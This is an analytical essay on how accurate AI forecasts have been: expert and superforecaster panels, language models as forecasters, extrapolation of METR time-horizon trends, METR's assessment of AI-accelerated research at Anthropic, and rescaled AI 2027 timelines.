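Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy, and 30% in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average squared error is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. Such questions also depend on company decisions. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so nobody could grade that forecast.

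### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP's eighth round, which included new forecasts of METR's time horizon. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared several of its forecasts with the results.

Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd had predicted six hours. He was much less accurate on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. He forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies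 passed $100 billion by July.

A panel's median forecast can hide wide disagreement among its members. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. The institute plans to identify the most accurate panel members and see what else they believe, which may be more useful than collecting another median forecast.

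AI's progress in mathematics again surprised nearly everyone. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions, by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though checking the proof could take years. Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that require new ideas.

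Some forecasts for 2026 were accurate, and others may have been too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. He thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year may prove too high. He also finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

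In January 2026, Cotra forecast whether AI would be able to do ten specific tasks by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. When she checked the forecasts on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), a language model had finished a Pokémon game and several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the Olympiad. She thought AI could probably also produce a simple story-based game. Of the harder tasks, she considered writing a paper fit for a leading mathematics journal met in spirit, but organising a wedding was still far off.

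Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her ten probabilities add up to five, so if they were well calibrated, AI would reach about five of the milestones by December. Reaching four by mid-August is only weak evidence of a faster pace, because she had not predicted when in the year each would happen. The grading was also difficult. AI systems had proved new mathematical results, but several readers doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough in a paper. Cotra relied heavily on two language models to help her grade. By early March, she already thought her forecast of METR's 50% time horizon, 24 hours by the end of the year, was clearly too low.

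### Sixty-nine predictions graded by their authors

The State of AI Report (2026) has the longest record of yearly predictions. It counts 48% of its 69 predictions as hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions don't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or test their calibration. A hit rate below half is not necessarily poor, because most of the predictions describe events that a cautious forecaster would have considered unlikely.

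The report's predictions made through 2024 were more accurate on research (63%) and industry (75%) than on investment and geopolitics (38% each), with half credit for partly correct predictions. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so one more correct prediction in either category would have raised its score to 63%.

They attribute many of their misses to timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. In 22 of the 23 misses, the predicted event did not happen in time. The exception was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline, when it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. Most of these predictions, like several of Brundage's, could be wrong only if the event did not happen in time, so this pattern is weaker evidence of overestimation than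 it seems.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for each grade, which lets outsiders check it. A few of the grades are generous. One prediction required a new image model to match the best existing one with a tenth as many parameters. The model that counted as a hit had about a fifth as many and scored slightly lower. Another required a language model trained on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, but the cited figures give 9.3 times. A third was that a large AI company would acquire or build a business making chips for running models. According to a note, the 2024 edition had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the report's stated policy is never to edit a prediction after publication. Counting these three as misses would lower the hit rate from 48% to 43%.

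### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Short-term forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI covers only about 18 months. Over a longer period, all four of Brundage's wrong forecasts for 2017 were too optimistic, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected too much of robots, and forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90% chance to an image-generation milestone that was not reached in 2023. The clearest underestimates date from 2021 onwards and concern language models' abilities, especially in mathematics, and the revenue these models earn.

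A benchmark's record score can't fall or exceed 100%, so a forecast of it can often miss by more in one direction than the other. When the best result on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low. Even if half of all such forecasts were too high and half too low, they would probably be too low on average. Near the top of a benchmark, the imbalance can reverse. When the record on SWE-bench Verified was 71.7%, a forecast of 88% could be up to 16.3 points too high but at most 12 points too low.

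Question selection has a similar effect. People write questions about benchmarks on which current systems score poorly, because nearly saturated ones are less interesting to forecast. Low scores also leave the most room for a surprising jump. Cotra pointed out that her ten tasks had a different bias, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI systems.

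The misses are also not independent. Advances in language models drove all four of the XPT results in mathematics and text, so someone who underestimated these models was likely to be wrong about all of them. For *n* questions whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a rough measure of how many independent questions they are worth is:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation was 0.7, the four questions gave about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones. Surveys overlap in the same way. Steinhardt's contest and the XPT both covered MATH and MMLU, so the XPT was only partly a new test of whether forecasters are too cautious.

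AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, so their accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that economists or the public would have done as well. Their revenue forecasts were too low, which is more informative because one would expect such an optimistic group to guess too high. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

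Published reviews by individual forecasters may also make forecasts look more accurate than they have been, because people with an embarrassing record may choose not to publish one. Todd's and Cotra's reviews are still useful because both forecasters recorded numbers beforehand.

Overconfidence is a more consistent problem than pessimism. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, analysed readers' answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He had asked for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. If three people answer 10–20%, 40–50% and 80–90%, for example, at least two of them must be wrong.

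Carlini could show this overconfidence without waiting for the outcomes, and he found it on the other questions too. Some of his readers expected rapid progress and others expected little. Wider ranges would have helped both groups, while moving every range upwards would have helped those who expected little progress but hurt those who expected rapid progress.

### Have language models matched the best human forecasters?

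Researchers have also tested language models as forecasters, mainly on general questions about politics, economics and sport. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws half its questions from data series such as share prices and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested, and 0.081 for superforecasters.

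The Forecasting Research Institute had extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably done so already. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several language models. A test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference either way.

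Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputed the claim. Its article *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, and Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams consistently did better than individuals. An earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons.

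Its other main objection is that models may copy market prices. ForecastBench includes the current market price in some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line*, an independent analysis, compared the benchmark's entrants with those prices and found that none clearly beat them after a correction for the 527 tests involved. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so this evidence counts against claims of superior judgement for both AI systems and human forecasters.

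Live tournaments don't rely on an old human baseline. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions, using a score in which zero means the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The latest gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be six points in either direction.

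These results weaken Good Judgment's argument that professionals still lead on Metaculus by a large margin. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. But four of the ten professionals in Wilson's comparison beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to a few selected systems.

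Some earlier claims of parity came from backtesting, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. Metaculus distrusts these results in its review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) because a model may have learned the outcome in training or found it through a search engine. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem.

The best AI systems now appear to forecast about as well as the best people on short-term general questions, though the evidence is too imprecise to show which are better. However, forecasting interest rates and elections well is only weak evidence of being able to forecast research. The XPT superforecasters, for example, had excellent general records but gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold.

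### Can language models predict research results?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. In their benchmark, CUSP, models predict whether and when an advance will happen, which method will achieve it, and how someone might achieve it.

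The models were good at recognising the method. GPT-5.4 chose the right one of four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when predicting whether an advance would happen, no model was right more than 53% of the time, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. On average, the models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years.

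The yes-or-no result may be weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems. Some questions describe a real finding and others an altered version, so a small change in wording can reverse the right answer. GPT-5.4 also scored close to 50% on advances published before its training data ended, so it may be failing to recognise obscure claims rather than failing to foresee them.

The predicted dates may be late partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the events. Suppose an advance is equally likely to appear in any month of 2026 or 2027. Predicting the middle of that period is unbiased, but a collection that ends in March 2026 includes only the advances that came early, so every forecast for those will look late. This can't explain all the late forecasts, though. In one test on a current benchmark, the models had access to the best OSWorld-Verified score as of April 2026, which was 79.6%,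 and had to predict when it would pass 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model predicted.

Dates for AI advances were easier to predict than dates for advances in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine. The average score for AI was 0.481, equivalent to being off by about seven months every time. In a separate test on 100 AI advances, people were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, which had the same evidence. The participants answered after the events and were supposed to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o is also much older than the best models in the main test.

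Training helps models with the narrower task of predicting which of two methods will perform better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods from the same paper and asked which had won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult older papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about half for the same model without this training.

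The comparison is a little harsh on untrained models. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model picked a different method the second time. Independent random guesses would score only 25% under this rule. A model that picked the same method both times on 80% of pairs and scored 52% overall would be right on 65% of those consistent pairs. Untrained models may therefore have had some skill that their inconsistency concealed.

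The researchers also compared their system with 25 experts in language processing. On 45 difficult pairs, the system was right on 29 (64.4%), and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). The difference of seven pairs is about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so it is weak evidence that the system is better than the experts. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on a small set of unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training.

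Most of the training and test results come from published papers, whose authors usually want their new method to win, so a system could do well by learning to recognise the new method. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions and found that accuracy did not depend on which method was newer, which makes this shortcut less likely. Their system still learned to predict what a paper would report, and as earlier sections showed, another group may not find the same winner after tuning both methods equally.

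In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained for the task matched or beat leading general models, which is evidence that training helps. The paper covers only language processing, and its data come from public leaderboards, which contain errors.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records of experiments, which took over 171,000 GPU-hours, rather than relying on published claims. Language models ranked proposed changes to an AI system by how much each would help. Giving them lessons from earlier experiments on the same system raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results by 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. These lessons often helped more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. When an automated research program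 used these predictions to choose its experiments, its best improvement was 15.8% larger. Lessons from other systems increased the program's best improvement by 11.6%.

Laboratories can use such rankings to save computing time. A model that forecasts next year's state of the art would also have to predict which experiments laboratories will run, how much compute they will use and when they will publish. None of these ranking studies tests whether a model can predict these things.

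## How far ahead can recent progress be projected?

A trend fitted to AI scores usually gives a usefully narrow range of forecasts for about a year ahead. Over five years, small errors in the yearly rate compound until the range includes almost any outcome. The rate may also change, and since November 2026 forecasters have argued mainly about whether AI systems are speeding up AI research.

### Why errors grow with distance

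A forecaster who extends a trend can be wrong for two reasons. Future yearly gains will vary around their average, and the average calculated from past years may itself be wrong. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond account for both in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), which models a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of its performance rises by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* years of data:

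error variance ≈ *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add *K*² to the variance every year. The second comes from the estimated drift. Averaging *m* past years gives this estimate a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster multiplies the estimate by *τ*, which multiplies its variance by *τ*².

The table gives the standard deviation of the error, in multiples of *K*:

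| Years of data | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 4.18 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 2.50 |

Suppose *K* is 0.4 and a forecaster has five years of data. The 80% range for next year then runs from the central forecast divided by 1.75 to the central forecast times 1.75. For a forecast five years ahead, the factor is about 5, so a central forecast of 100 has a range of roughly 20 to 500.

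When a forecast covers more years than the data, uncertainty about the average rate of progress adds more error than all the future shocks do. Many AI data series cover only two or three years, so forecasts soon reach this point. Testing more models within those years reduces measurement error, but it does not show how much the rate varies from year to year.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the drift never changes and that the forecaster knows *K*. A few years of data give only a rough estimate of *K*.

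### The choice of fitting period

METR's January 2026 estimates of the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, show how much depends on the starting date of the fit. The horizon doubled every 196 days in the full series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The highest horizon in that release was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Extending each trend from there gives:

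| Data since | Doubling time | One year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 1.7 working years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 42 working years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 4,000 working years |

A working year here is 2,000 hours. The fastest projection is almost five times the slowest after one year, and more than 2,000 times the slowest after five. Nobody could time a person on a 4,000-year task, so that figure mainly shows that the calculation has gone beyond what can be measured.

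Starting the trend at a recent date excludes years when developers used different methods, but it also leaves fewer models to fit. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January release, notes that when METR first suggested that progress might have accelerated in 2024, it had only six data points. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without a large jump.

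Later measurements do not show which of the three trends was right. Opus 4.6 appeared about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, when the trends implied horizons of 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR's estimate for it was about 12 hours, above all three, but fell to about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. For June 2026, the trends implied roughly 11, 16 and 28 hours. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that month ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, too wide a range to favor any one trend.

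Opus 4.6's figure is therefore the latest that is reasonably usable, and it covers less than a quarter of the forecast year. The comparison is also slightly biased against the trends, because METR later corrected an error that inflated the horizons of recent models, including the 320-minute figure.

### Has the trend already changed?

The combined benchmark scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index provides a longer record. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of improvement and found one in April 2024, when the best models went from improving by 0.352 units per year to 0.689 units per year, 1.95 times as fast.

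They had first tested their method on artificial data. It usually detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. In the historical data, the increase fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set. METR's time horizons point to a similar change, from a doubling time of seven months to about four. Both measures cover many of the same models, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

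Ho and colleagues also checked what an extrapolation made in September 2024 would have predicted for the following year. It would have been slightly too low. Every model that later set a record on the scale was a reasoning model, a type that OpenAI introduced that September. The researchers deliberately chose the worst possible date for the test, so the small error is encouraging for forecasts one year ahead, though it is much weaker evidence about longer ones.

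Their own forecast covers three years. A single line fitted to all the record-setting models rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Starting from GPT-5's ability of 2.65, the line reaches 4.3 in October 2028. Under their formula for converting ability into a time horizon, uncertainty in the slope alone gives horizons from about 440 to 5,000 hours, a factor of 11. At 40 hours a week, that is 11 weeks to well over two years of work.

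The paper gives this range as 2.6 to 30 weeks, which matches only if a week has 168 hours. Its central figure of 17 weeks is too high, because its own formula gives about 8 weeks of that length. A reader who took the published figures as working weeks would greatly underestimate the forecast.

Ge and colleagues interpret the same years in the opposite way. Besides their single sigmoid, they fitted a model with one sigmoid for basic ability and another for reasoning. In this model, growth in basic ability was fastest on 21 November 2024, and growth from reasoning would peak on 6 June 2026. Progress would then level off unless there was a new advance.

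Until about 3 July 2026, this model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either. An invented example shows why. Both curves start at one hour and initially double at the same rate, but the sigmoid has a ceiling of 100 hours:

| Doublings | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 13.9 hours |
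| 5 | 32 hours | 24.4 hours |
| 7 | 128 hours | 56.4 hours |

At 16 hours, the limit of METR's earlier task suite, the curves differ by about 13%, far less than the errors in the human completion times. The measure therefore stopped working at about the point where it could have distinguished between the curves.

Other evidence counts against an early plateau. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose faster from October 2025 to October 2026 than before, on an index similar to Epoch's. Ho and colleagues' formula converts steady growth on such an index into exponential growth in the time horizon, so faster growth is the opposite of what Ge and colleagues' model predicts. The comparison is indirect because it relies on a different measure and covers only one company.

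### What could change the slope?

The cost of compute is the clearest potential limit on continued progress. Even if compute grew only fourfold a year, the low end of the past range given by Sarma and colleagues, the largest training run would use 1,024 times as much after five years. If computing per dollar improved by 40% a year, the cost of that run would still have to rise about 2.9-fold annually, from $1 billion today to about $190 billion in five years.

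Revenue may pay for part of that increase. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. That effect fades once Anthropic earns most of the revenue, and the overall rate then depends on whether Anthropic can sustain its own growth.

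The chip factories, power stations and grid connections needed for more computing power also take years to build, so a shortage could slow training even while investors remain willing to pay. Human-written text accumulates slowly too, although developers can partly replace it with practice problems and examples written by models.

A new training method can speed up progress, at least for a while. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A forecaster who fits a trend only to the years when reinforcement learning was expanding fast would project a temporary speedup as if it were permanent.

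Companies and governments could also slow progress deliberately. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The effect of an industry-wide pause can't be estimated from past scores because they don't include one. Many forecasters therefore state what they expect if no pause happens, without estimating how likely a pause is.

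### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The remaining possibility is that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. METR investigated this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. It reviewed data on unreleased models, computing and staff, interviewed about 15 employees, and published the results on 5 November 2026.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought it could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

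METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in that conclusion.

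Staff estimates were much larger. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and individual productivity does not translate directly into company-wide progress. Still, the two figures are compatible. If 55% of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, the whole project finishes about twice as fast.

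There are several reasons to doubt the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. One company can speed up by catching up with its rivals' methods while the industry's pace stays the same. METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed more than AI in late 2025, when the faster growth began.

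METR also warned that growth during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, could have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look fast by comparison. Its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Naam's evidence from everyday research supports this objection. It does not directly contradict METR's finding, however, because it includes little about Anthropic, which he says has not released comparable detail.

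Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

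The estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, argues that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. A forecaster with only public scores would therefore have weaker evidence of acceleration, and would get it later.

There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. It is even less certain whether the speedup will lead to further speedups, because AI's contribution would have to keep growing faster than the remaining problems get harder.

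### Rescaling the AI 2027 scenario

A forecaster can also update a whole scenario by comparing its early predictions with events. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progressing from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, gave each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

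They estimated an overall pace of about 65%. The simplest way to rescale a date is then:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The scenario's transition runs from 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 2.7 to 4.2 years after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data suggested a pace of about 75%, which would put the transition between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, and in February their model, adjusted for this, gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

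The results behind the single percentage were very uneven. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace of the curve published with the scenario. That curve contained an error, though, and the pace was 104% of that in a trajectory from the model the writers had intended to use.

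The 65% figure also depends on the method of averaging. It is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%.

According to a critique quoted on Second Thoughts, the 65% mostly reflects benchmarks, data-centre construction and other measures with no direct link to real-world ability, and the speedup AI gave to software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. This is a serious objection because everything in the scenario's final year depends on that speedup. Simply rescaling the scenario assumes that every part of it moves at the same pace, including the parts that have not begun.

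Within months, the estimate for that speedup had reversed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the reversal probably reflects real change, and part comes from the forecasters' switch from their own estimates to METR's.

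### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The group's forecasts have changed during 2026. In February, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

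The group originally dated this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this method seriously flawed because nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be long enough for AI to replace the engineers. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They subtracted 1 from the uplift to isolate AI's contribution, then estimated how quickly that contribution doubles.

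By November the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided nobody substantially and deliberately slowed progress. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest predicted dates, had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%.

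The November update used several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
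| Keeping only the runs of the group's main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears. Several of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's analysis of it, so an error in either would shift those dates together. The last method also relies on a model that did not anticipate the result. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the model was wrong, but the filtered forecast still depends on the few runs that happened to match it.

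The projection also depends heavily on the curve chosen. In one variant, the group assumed that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November 2026. Many curves fit those two values, and they give very different speedups for November 2027. A straight line gives 2.7-fold, and exponential growth in the speedup itself gives 3.4-fold. If only the amount above 1 grows exponentially, as in the August method for coding, the speedup reaches 9.6-fold.

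*Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply to the update, accepts that a SAR could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance somewhat below 50%. It argues against expecting superintelligence that year, because small changes in an accelerating trend can move the date considerably.

### Comparing the long-range dates

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave a much later date in its survey of April and May 2026. Its experts' median for artificial general intelligence is 2050, and its superforecasters' is 2047. The forecasts differ in what they describe as well as when they expect it:

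| Source | What it concerns | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks | About twice the earlier pace; no date for future systems | None; it describes October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Presumably the same |
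| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100, by the judgement of most of the panel |

LEAP's date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. The median panellist gave that an 80% chance, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, half of 80%. Without the condition, the date by which the chance reaches 50% must be later.

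The 2027 and 2050 dates differ partly because the milestones are defined differently. A SAR could transform AI research without being able to practise law or run a hospital. But the AI Futures Project's broader milestone requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating nine professionals in ten, and the group still gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028. So the two groups disagree substantially about the pace of progress, even after allowing for the slowdown condition and LEAP's survey predating METR's report.

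Median long-range forecasts have also been unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Different wordings of the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. A forecast of 2050 is best treated as very uncertain, since one year's news could move it by more than a decade.

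These disagreements should become easier to judge long before 2050. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or that substantially automate more than half of AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies that the research milestone should be reached by the end of 2027.
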